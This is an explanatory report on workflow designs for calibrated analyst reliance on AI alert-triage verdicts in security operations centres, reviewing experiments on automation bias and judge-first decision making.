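# Workflow designs for calibrated reliance on AI in security operations

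## How AI verdicts enter alert triage and where each design intervenes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Most alerts are harmless, and analysts must pick out the few real attacks, a job known as triage. Many SOCs now give part of that job to software built on large language models, which reads an alert, gathers context and returns a verdict of benign or malicious. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reported in June that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

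Analysts pass on an AI model's mistakes if they accept every verdict, and they get little help from the model if they repeat every investigation. Workflow designs for calibrated reliance are meant to help analysts follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They set when an analyst sees the verdict, who reviews an alert when the analyst and model disagree, and how the team checks alerts that no person opened.

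### The path of one alert

An alert begins with a detection rule. In a password spray, for example, an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. Login records flow into a central system, which raises an alert when a rule matches the pattern of failures. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) call this detection stage the upstream layer in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Downstream, software or people filter out alerts that are very likely harmless, rank the rest, group related alerts into incidents and interpret the result. Traditionally a "tier 1" analyst makes the first assessment and a "tier 2" analyst investigates whatever looks serious.

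A model now classifies the alert before the tier 1 analyst sees it. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which handles password-spray alerts in a preview version, runs automatically when such an alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself and examines the evidence. If it classifies the alert as a false positive, meaning an alarm about harmless activity, it resolves the alert without waiting for anyone. If it finds a true positive, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The analyst who opens the incident sees a card with the verdict and the main evidence for it, and can view the steps that led to the verdict and change the classification.

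The automatic branch can handle most alerts. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90% of the emails users report as suspicious are false positives, and its agent resolves these itself.

Google's equivalent shows the analyst more of how it reached its verdict. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes software that waits five minutes by default for late events to arrive, then investigates for about a minute on average. It first looks for activity that is benign with high confidence, and ends the investigation if the risk is low. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and runs further searches. The analyst sees a true-positive or false-positive verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and a timeline of the steps. According to Google's *Agentic Automation*, the verdict and confidence score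 can also drive later steps in an automated playbook, so a customer could use them to decide which alerts still need a person.

Both products are verdict-first, meaning the analyst sees the model's verdict before recording their own. In a judge-first workflow, the analyst commits to a verdict before seeing the model's.

Product documentation describes what customers can turn on, but customers differ in how much they allow. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, August 2026) reported that 57% of respondents whose SOCs use AI still require a person to review every verdict before closure. The other 43% do not, but that figure does not show how many of their alerts close without review. These percentages deserve some caution because they rest on about 100 answers, from the 40% of the 250 people surveyed who run AI in their SOC. Kohgadai also directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which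 sells AI alert triage.

A review requirement also does not ensure that analysts check the AI's verdicts, because an analyst can comply by clicking "approve" on forty benign verdicts in a row without checking any of them.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means following the model's verdict when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Overreliance is following an incorrect verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

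| | Analyst follows the verdict | Analyst departs from the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Calibrated reliance: the correct verdict stands | Underreliance: the analyst replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance: the model's error stands | Calibrated reliance: the analyst corrects the error |

An analyst who follows a wrong benign verdict misses a real attack by closing the alert as benign, while one who follows a wrong malicious verdict sends colleagues to investigate harmless activity. Underreliance can also cause missed attacks if an analyst dismisses a correct malicious verdict. Teaching analysts to distrust the model will therefore not necessarily reduce missed attacks.

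We can calculate two rates directly from the table. Suppose an analyst follows *a* and rejects *b* of the AI's right verdicts, and follows *c* and rejects *d* of its wrong ones.

- Agreement rate = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of an analyst's decisions that match the model's verdict.
- Follow-when-wrong rate = *c* / (*c* + *d*), the share of wrong model verdicts that the analyst accepts.

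A SOC can compute the agreement rate from its ordinary logs, because the calculation needs only the two verdicts on each alert. The follow-when-wrong rate measures overreliance directly, but someone has to establish separately which AI verdicts were wrong.

The table classifies decisions but doesn't measure the effort behind them. By this definition, an analyst who reinvestigates every alert from scratch and always gets the right answer has perfectly calibrated reliance, even though the model has saved no time. An evaluation of any workflow design therefore has to measure analyst hours as well as errors.

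Some writers define calibrated reliance by the process a person follows rather than by the outcome. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, uses the term for clinicians who work out their own possible diagnoses first, then weigh the system's answer alongside the other evidence and look into any conflict. This definition includes something close to a judge-first workflow. If the term refers only to outcomes, experiments can test whether judging first produces calibrated reliance.

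### How strongly a wrong suggestion can pull: the mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) measured automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

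| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The very experienced readers still misrated more than half of the mammograms that carried a wrong suggestion. They had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The inexperienced readers deferred to the system more than either other group when it suggested too high a category. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias in those cases, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. An inflated category is closer to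 a false alarm than to a missed cancer, so the comparison between groups is more relevant to wrong malicious verdicts than to wrong benign ones.

The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% compares mammograms that carried right suggestions with mammograms that carried wrong ones. No one read the images unaided, a gap the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Right suggestions may have lifted accuracy above the readers' unaided level, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard for anybody, so the 60-point difference does not measure how much harm the system did. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a reader could also reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a different wrong category. The inexperienced readers' 80.2% error rate on wrong suggestions is therefore an upper limit on how often they adopted those suggestions.

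Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that trained readers are susceptible to bad advice, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens in routine work. It's unclear which way the high error rate distorts the result. Readers who noticed frequent mistakes could have grown suspicious, in which case rarer mistakes might mislead more readers.

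A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. A missed cancer resembles a benign verdict on a real attack more closely than an inflated BI-RADS category does. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

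None of these people were security analysts. An analyst can search the logs for more evidence about a doubtful verdict, which should make errors easier to catch than in a fixed image. But the analyst also reads the model's fluent explanation of its verdict. Sánchez says such language may convey more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

Dratsch, the mammography experiment's lead author, suggested safeguards in the RSNA release such as showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures. Google's and Microsoft's triage products already display confidence levels or reasoning, but when this information appears beside a verdict, the analyst still sees the verdict before judging the alert.

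### An invented SOC

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a week, and 50 of them are attacks. The model closes 8,000 alerts by itself and passes the other 2,000 to analysts with a verdict on each.

| What the model does with the alert | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it benign and closes it | 4 | 7,996 | 8,000 |
| Calls it benign and passes it to an analyst | 6 | 1,754 | 1,760 |
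| Calls it malicious and passes it to an analyst | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Microsoft's agent closes everything it labels benign, but this model closes only some of it. A team could set this up by allowing automatic closure only above a certain confidence level.

Of the 2,000 verdicts that analysts see, 206 (10.3%) are wrong, with 200 harmless alerts called malicious and 6 attacks called benign. Five out of six malicious verdicts are false alarms, so analysts get plenty of practice in overruling them. Only about one in 293 of the 1,760 benign verdicts is wrong, so an analyst could work for days without seeing one, but these are the errors that become missed attacks. Analysts who followed every verdict would miss all six attacks, and with the four among the auto-closed alerts, the SOC would miss 10 of its 50 attacks.

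Overall accuracy conceals this. Across the whole week the model is right on 9,790 alerts, or 97.9%. A program that called every alert benign would be right on 99.5% and catch nothing. Recall, the share of real attacks that the model calls malicious, is more informative, and here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Among the practitioners whom Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, surveyed, only 25% said that their organisations track recall. (Bromiley also works at Prophet Security.)

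The model labels only 2% of the harmless alerts malicious, but harmless alerts are so numerous that these false alarms outnumber the correct malicious verdicts five to one. This is the base-rate problem, which Ndichu and colleagues trace to earlier work by Axelsson.

The example assumes that 0.5% of alerts are linked to attacks, but Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which the figure was about 0.01% of daily alerts. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include one attack, so a real team would have far fewer cases from which to learn how its model fails. The invented SOC is also large, with roughly 1,430 alerts a day, while Kohgadai gives a median of about 100 and a mean close to 1,000.

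Redoing all the work would avoid overreliance, but few teams have the staff time to do it. Kohgadai's respondents estimated that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. Even at 45 minutes each, the 2,000 alerts would take 1,500 hours, a full working week for about 38 analysts.

### Six designs and the points where they act

Two of the designs below change what the analyst sees before deciding. The other four check decisions or people at other points in the workflow.

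- Judge-first: the analyst examines the alert and records a verdict, and only then does the software reveal the model's verdict. This acts between the model's verdict and the analyst's final decision.
- Evidence shown without a verdict: the analyst receives the material that the model gathered, such as login history or the reputation of an internet address, but not its conclusion. It acts where the alert reaches the analyst's screen.
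- Disagreement review: when analyst and model differ, the alert goes to a further reviewer, who may carry out a blind check, meaning a review without sight of the model's verdict. It acts after the analyst's decision and before the team closes or escalates the alert.
- Sampling audit: someone re-examines a randomly drawn share of closed alerts to estimate how many the model or the analysts closed wrongly. It acts after closure.
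- Agreement tracking: the team computes each analyst's agreement rate over weeks or months and looks for people who almost always, or hardly ever, match the model. It acts on the accumulated record of decisions and does not touch any single alert on its way through.
- Reliance drill: the team plants deliberate errors in the AI output and observes whether the analyst catches them. It acts where the model's verdict enters the analyst's queue.

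The designs address different errors. In the invented SOC, disagreement review can catch a wrong benign verdict only if the analyst has already rejected it. When the analyst and model make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to review and the attack is missed. Judge-first could help here by making the analyst's verdict more independent of the model's, which is one reason to combine the two designs. Neither covers the 8,000 auto-closed alerts, because no analyst gives a verdict on them. Of the six designs, only the sampling audit covers these alerts, and it has few attacks to find: four in total, or one in every 2,000 alerts.

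Agreement tracking and reliance drills both concern the analyst's habits, but a high agreement rate doesn't show whether the analyst never checks the model or checks carefully and finds it right. In a drill, the team knows the correct answer because it planted the error, so it can estimate the follow-when-wrong rate directly. Google measures its agent by comparing the agent's verdicts with human experts' verdicts on the same alerts, which it calls "verdict alignment". Agreement tracking uses the same comparison to learn about the analyst. Sánchez proposes using disagreement and override rates as safety indicators in medicine, but says the idea still needs prospective validation.

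Existing products can make some of these designs awkward to adopt. In a queue like Microsoft's, the agent closes alerts it classifies as benign and leaves open those it classifies as malicious. Hiding the verdict card would not be enough for judge-first there, because an analyst who sees that the agent has handled an alert and left it open can infer the verdict. The team would have to mix in some alerts that the agent classified as benign, and remove the classification from every alert, before an analyst could judge without knowing the agent's verdict.

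## Experiments outside security on judging before seeing the AI's answer

A SOC would have to rework a queue like Microsoft's to have analysts make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so it needs some reason to expect better decisions. Researchers outside security have tested this approach on people picking ingredients, reading X-rays of dogs, judging criminal cases, comparing faces and choosing how to teach a class.

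### Two predictions about a first judgment

People who judge first have something to compare with the AI's answer. An analyst who has already decided that a login looks malicious will notice if the model labels it benign, and has a reason to look again. If the analyst reads the benign verdict first, they may look only for evidence that fits it.

The opposite prediction is that judging first will make people stick to their own mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, describes both possibilities and links the second to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. Judging first replaces the anchor of a verdict-first workflow, the AI's answer, with the person's own answer, which may be worse.

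Both predictions imply that judge-first lowers the agreement rate, so we can't use a lower rate to decide between them. We have to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong and cases where it was right. Judge-first improves calibration if people follow fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. If they follow fewer of both, they have only become harder to persuade, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right.

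### Meals, X-rays and criminal cases

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think. The 199 participants, all users of the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In every case, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could catch these errors by comparing the picture with the AI's list of ingredients.

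The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- Decide-first: participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- On-demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button to see it.

Only decide-first is a judge-first workflow, because participants in the other two designs did not record an answer before seeing the suggestion. The researchers compared all three designs with no AI and with two verdict-first designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation at once. The table gives the adjusted averages for choosing the ingredient to remove.

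| | No AI | Verdict-first | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People who were forced to think followed the AI's wrong answers 16 percentage points less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. For the full answer, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

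Buçinca and colleagues reported the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them. The 16-point fall is therefore an average over the three designs, and decide-first alone might produce a larger or smaller one.

Accuracy over all the questions barely differed between the forcing and verdict-first designs. The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, so they must have lowered accuracy when it was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and a rough calculation from the adjusted averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time under the forcing designs and about 72% under verdict-first. A loss of around five points on three-quarters of the questions is enough to roughly cancel a 19-point gain on the rest.

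These participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) instead studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, doing a task close to their daily work. Each examined 40 dog X-rays and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers next to the X-ray from the start. The other recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's answers, and could then revise their own.

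The AI was a real system that Mars was considering for deployment, and it was more accurate than the participants. Radiologists who judged first agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their provisional answer when the AI disagreed. Those who saw the AI's answer first relied on it more, which improved their diagnoses, but only slightly because they also copied its errors.

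This looks more like general resistance to the AI than like calibrated reliance. The exception was critical or life-threatening findings, for which the order made very little difference. That is encouraging for high-stakes work, but a radiologist knows from a finding's name that it is serious, while a security analyst does not know in advance which alert is the attack.

The X-rays resembled an alert queue in that only 7% of the possible findings were present. They were also unusually hard to read, because the researchers favoured images on which experts had disagreed. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the truth, so some of the AI's "errors" on these images may be debatable.

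Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy from judging first, and that a previous experiment led by Fogliato detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in an online panel read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave them an assessment of each case, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, which they could then confirm or modify. The other half confirmed or modified the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment with the assessment no longer on the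 screen.

| Accuracy in the case where the AI was wrong | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-first group | 66.2% (had not seen the AI's assessment) | 43.2% (AI's assessment on screen) |
| Verdict-first group | 34.2% (AI's assessment on screen) | 36.8% (AI's assessment no longer on screen) |

The researchers emphasise the gap between people who had not yet seen the AI's error (66.2%) and people who had (36.8%). This gap shows that a wrong assessment reduces accuracy, but not that judging first protects people from it. To test that, we need to compare the two groups after both had seen the error. At that point, 43.2% of the judge-first group were accurate, against 34.2% of the verdict-first group, and the difference was not significant.

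Only 10 of the 74 people in the judge-first group and 15 of the 76 in the verdict-first group adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. In the judge-first group, 32 gave the right answer, so the remaining 32 must have settled on "medium". After judging the case themselves, they lost confidence in their own conclusion more than they gave in to the AI. An analyst choosing between benign and malicious has no middle option, but can escalate an alert to avoid deciding.

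The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. With the wrong assessments on the screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group got all three of those cases right, compared with 29.5% of the verdict-first group. Similar shares of the two groups, 21.1% and 24.2% respectively, adopted a wrong assessment at least once.

### Yan's trial with trainee teachers

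Yan tested the two predictions directly by making half of the AI's recommendations right and half wrong. The trial randomised 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university to three groups of 80. Participants read descriptions of classroom situations, then chose a teaching plan from four options and a reason for it from another four. In one situation, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

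The judge-first group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The verdict-first group saw the recommendation, answered, and then had a chance to reconsider. A third group worked without AI. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the choices of a panel of seven experts. After excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed, Yan analysed 72 people in the judge-first group and 76 in the verdict-first group, each of whom answered 12 questions.

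| | Judge-first | Verdict-first | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the recommendation was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% | 1.91 (1.41 to 2.59) |
| Copied the whole recommendation when it was wrong | 25.8% | 46.8% | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.55) |
| Correct when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) |

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. Judging first roughly doubled the odds, from 0.59 (37.3% correct) to 1.15 (53.5% correct). The odds ratio in the table also adjusts for how well each person did on practice questions without AI. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

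This is much better evidence for judge-first than the earlier experiments because it compares final answers, given after both groups had seen the recommendation. The effect of judging first also differed significantly between right and wrong recommendations, which would be surprising if judging first only made people more stubborn. When the recommendation was wrong, people who judged first did about as well as people with no AI, while the verdict-first group did worse than both.

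Judging first may lower accuracy when the AI is right, even though the difference in the last row isn't statistically significant. The trial may have been too small to detect an effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13. Relative to the verdict-first group's accuracy of 66.2%, the trial is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 12 points, to about 54%, to a gain of nearly three points.

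The best single estimate is also a loss, of about 4.5 points (odds ratio 0.82). This is larger than the one-point gap in the raw percentages because the judge-first group did slightly better on the practice questions. On two related measures, people who judged first were also less likely to choose the right reason (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.02), and their answers matched right recommendations slightly less closely. Neither difference was significant, and the measures overlap, so they aren't independent evidence of a loss, but they do make it harder to assume that there is none.

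To show that a loss is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say three points, and recruit enough people for the confidence interval to rule out anything larger. This is called a non-inferiority trial. Yan states that the study was not one, and did not calculate in advance how many participants it would need.

The trial has other weaknesses. Yan did not publicly register the analysis plan beforehand, and assigned people to groups in a spreadsheet without hiding the allocation from whoever ran the study. All participants saw the same 12 questions in the same order. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, Yan edited each one to contain one central error, and the experts who approved them had also approved the answer key. Only the verdict-first group received a prompt to reread the question and reconsider, so the groups differed in more than the order of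 events. If the prompt had any effect, it should have helped that group, so it probably doesn't explain the advantage of judging first.

### Face matching with an AI that is rarely wrong

Half of the recommendations in Yan's trial were wrong, an error rate far higher than a SOC would accept in a tool. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a real face-recognition model and kept its actual error rate of 7.5%. Members of the public living in Germany looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person. They knew the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they never learned whether their answers were correct.

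The last of three experiments comes closest to judge-first. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start, and 40 under a conditional design, where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They then gave a second answer.

| Share of all final answers | Verdict-first | Conditional design |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
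| Matched a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Matched a wrong AI answer without seeing it | – | 1.92% |
| Correct | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Both designs beat working without AI but did not differ significantly from each other in overall accuracy. The AI alone would have scored 92.5%.

The detailed results go against the usual argument for judge-first. People in the conditional design did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They ended up agreeing with about 38% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 28% in the verdict-first design. Most of this agreement came from errors that the person and the AI shared. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant's first answer contained the same mistake, so there was no contradiction to prompt a second look.

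Kokje and colleagues point out that overreliance was lower in the conditional design if we leave out the shared errors. That comparison is biased toward the conditional design because it removes people who misjudged the faces on their own, but we can't remove the equivalent people from the verdict-first condition, since they never gave an unaided answer. A missed attack is also just as bad for a SOC whether the analyst deferred to the model or made the same mistake independently.

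We shouldn't read too much into the reversal, though. An error rate of 7.5% leaves only three wrong answers in each set of 40, so the result depends on nine pairs of faces. Experiments with realistic error rates generally have this problem, because researchers need more people and cases to measure how people respond to rarer errors.

Another of the experiments let 80 participants decide when to see the AI's answer, and they asked for it on 27% of the pairs. On-demand advice made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, and didn't significantly change their accuracy when it was wrong or overall. People tended to ask when they were unsure and then followed the answers they saw, including wrong ones, so choosing when to consult the AI did little to protect them from its mistakes.

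In a further experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and saw a similarity score for the two faces either automatically or on request. The score did not improve accuracy either way. This is a reason not to expect too much from the confidence levels that triage products display, although a similarity score gives less information about the reasons for a verdict than the explanations in those products do.

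### Do people hold on to their first answer?

In the face-matching experiment, people often accepted good advice after committing to an answer, contrary to the anchoring objection. Participants switched to the right answer 59% of the time when the AI contradicted a wrong first answer, but gave up a right first answer only 16% of the time when the AI contradicted it. They could evidently tell, to some extent, when the AI was right.

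The trainee teachers in Yan's judge-first group also revised their answers. They went from wrong to right on 19.5% of the questions where the recommendation was right, and from right to wrong on 10.3% of the questions where it was wrong. These are percentages of all questions of each type, not just those people first got wrong or right, but they show that people still took advice after giving a first answer. In the criminal cases, people in the judge-first group gave up their first answers too easily, and their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the AI's error.

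The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, rarely revised their answers. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from Grgic-Hlaca and others, whose participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer program's estimate. The participants changed their predictions in only a minority of cases, but they knew the program was right just 68% of the time, which is a sensible reason to keep their own predictions.

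The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it may well apply to experts. The radiologists had more reason than the lay participants to trust their own judgment, and in that respect they resemble SOC analysts. But there were only 19 radiologists, and they judged images chosen for their difficulty, so we can't tell whether their expertise or the task made them resistant.

One practical reply to the objection is to ask people for a reason before they keep or change an answer. Yan suggests that teacher-training courses try a version of this, in which students identify the evidence for and against the AI's recommendation and justify any revision. The trial didn't test this step, which might make people weigh the AI's answer more carefully or just give them practice in defending what they already thought.

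### Forcing people to question an AI's plan

Triage agents work in steps and may show an analyst their plan, so the analyst can question the plan as well as the verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on AI-written plans for office writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Their 214 participants each completed five tasks, three of which had a deliberate error in the plan that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

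All participants read the AI's plan and draft and rated how ready the work was to use. The "Assumptions" group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. The "WhatIf" group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the error.

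Every group had seen the AI's work before the forcing step, so none of this was judge-first. The design is closer to adding a question to a screen that already shows the AI's verdict. In triage, an analyst might have to name the assumption that led the model to treat an internet address as belonging to the company's own remote-access service.

People who examined assumptions overlooked the errors significantly less often than people who considered what-if questions. However, neither group differed significantly from the group with no forcing step, and doing both was no better. The experiment supports examining assumptions over considering what-if questions, but gives little support for adding either step.

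Even the comparison between the two questions is uncertain. In a regression that accounted for differences between tasks and between people, the "Assumptions" group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no forcing step, which reverses the order in the raw results. The regression also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on the tasks containing errors, so a likely explanation is that its coding swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback. Until someone settles this, the experiment is a weak basis for choosing a prompt in a SOC.

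### What judging first costs

Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists spent about the same time whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. In Yan's trial, the verdict-first group took somewhat longer, but its extra prompt to reconsider may explain that. The meal experiment deliberately added a 30-second wait, and other research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found that forcing steps improved decisions but took more time.

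The radiology result may not hold in triage. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either workflow, so recording an answer first adds little work. Much of the time an AI saves in triage comes from analysts not having to investigate from scratch. If an analyst normally reads the verdict and closes the alert within a minute, a proper first judgment could take as long as a full investigation. Requiring one for every alert analysts see in the invented SOC would bring back the 1,500 hours of work the model was meant to reduce.

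Showing the analyst the model's evidence without its verdict would save the time spent searching, but the analyst would also miss anything the model's search missed. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from missing an ingredient that participants could see in the picture. An analyst who sees only the records the model retrieved can't spot a missing record in the same way.

The conditional design from the face-matching experiment saves a different step, the second decision. Based on the published percentages, the AI contradicted the participant's first answer on about 15% of the pairs, and only those required a second decision. The AI was wrong in about 36% of these contradictions, compared with 7.5% of all pairs, so the extra effort went where the AI's errors were concentrated. But participants still had to make a first judgment on every pair, and in triage that is the labor-intensive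 part.

People also tend to like these workflows less. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the verdict-first ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings of trust and preference were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful and were less likely to say it had made them faster or more confident, even though the measured times were similar.

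A SOC can use such ratings to judge whether analysts are likely to resist a workflow, but the ratings are a poor guide to whether it works. In the meal experiment, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but those who answered them overlooked more errors than those who examined assumptions.

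The benefit may also vary between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of choosing which ingredient to remove, so the difference may matter mainly for decisions with several parts.

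The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A SOC that has analysts judge first and leaves them to ask for help may therefore get fewer requests on the alerts where a second opinion would be useful. Sending disagreements to a reviewer automatically would avoid this.

### How far the results carry over to triage

The experiments differ from triage, and from each other, in how often the AI was wrong and how many decisions each person made.

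| Setting | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Decisions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 60% | 5 |
| Yan | 50% | 12 |
| Agudo and colleagues, both experiments | 33% | 3 or 9 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 25% | 24 |
| Kokje and colleagues, conditional design | 7.5% | 120 |
| Invented SOC, all verdicts that analysts see | 10.3% | Repeated all day |
| Invented SOC, benign verdicts that analysts see | 0.3% | Repeated all day |

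The error rate matters because it determines how often judge-first has a chance to help and how often it has a chance to hurt. Suppose that a share *e* of the AI's answers are wrong. If judging first gains *g* percentage points of accuracy on those answers and loses *l* points on the right ones, then:

Change in overall accuracy = *e* × *g* − (1 − *e*) × *l*

Yan's adjusted estimates correspond to a gain of about 16 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of about 4.5 when it is right. If half of the recommendations were wrong, judging first would raise overall accuracy by nearly 6 points. If 10.3% were wrong, as in the invented SOC, it would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. The gain and loss cancel out at an error rate of roughly 22%. But if the true loss is only the one point in Yan's raw percentages, judging first would still raise accuracy slightly at 10.3%. Whether the design helps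 or hurts a team whose model is usually right therefore depends on the size of the loss, which was not statistically significant in the trial.

A SOC might accept lower overall accuracy in return for fewer missed attacks, but judging first doesn't guarantee fewer missed attacks either. In the invented SOC, analysts see six attacks that the model calls benign. Yan's judge-first group copied wrong recommendations 21 percentage points less often, and the same change here would catch about 1.3 more of the six. Analysts also see 40 attacks that the model correctly calls malicious. If judging first made them reject another 4.5% of those verdicts, they would dismiss 1.8 more attacks, which is more than the 1.3 gained. If they rejected only another 1%, they would dismiss 0.4 more. Percentages from trainee teachers won't apply exactly to alerts, but the calculation shows why a SOC should measure how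 judging first affects analysts' responses to correct malicious verdicts as well as to wrong benign ones.

A workflow could limit the damage by letting an analyst's first judgment add scrutiny but not remove it. An analyst could escalate an alert that the model called benign, but closing one that the model called malicious would require a second person. This would protect the 40 correct malicious verdicts, but it would also require extra review of the 200 false alarms.

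People may also rely more on an AI that rarely errs. Kokje and colleagues cite work by Carragher and Hancock in which participants relied more on a face-matching system when it was more accurate, even though nobody had told them its accuracy. Analysts who learn that benign verdicts are almost always right would presumably defer to them more than participants did in most of these experiments. There would then be more overreliance for judging first to correct, but analysts would also have less reason to take their own first judgment seriously.

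Repetition makes that second possibility more worrying. An analyst in the invented SOC who enters "benign" every time without looking will be right on almost 98% of alerts. Such a first judgment meets the workflow's requirement but gives the analyst nothing useful to compare with the model's verdict. If 38 analysts shared the alerts equally, each would see a wrong benign verdict about once every six weeks, usually with no sign that it was wrong.

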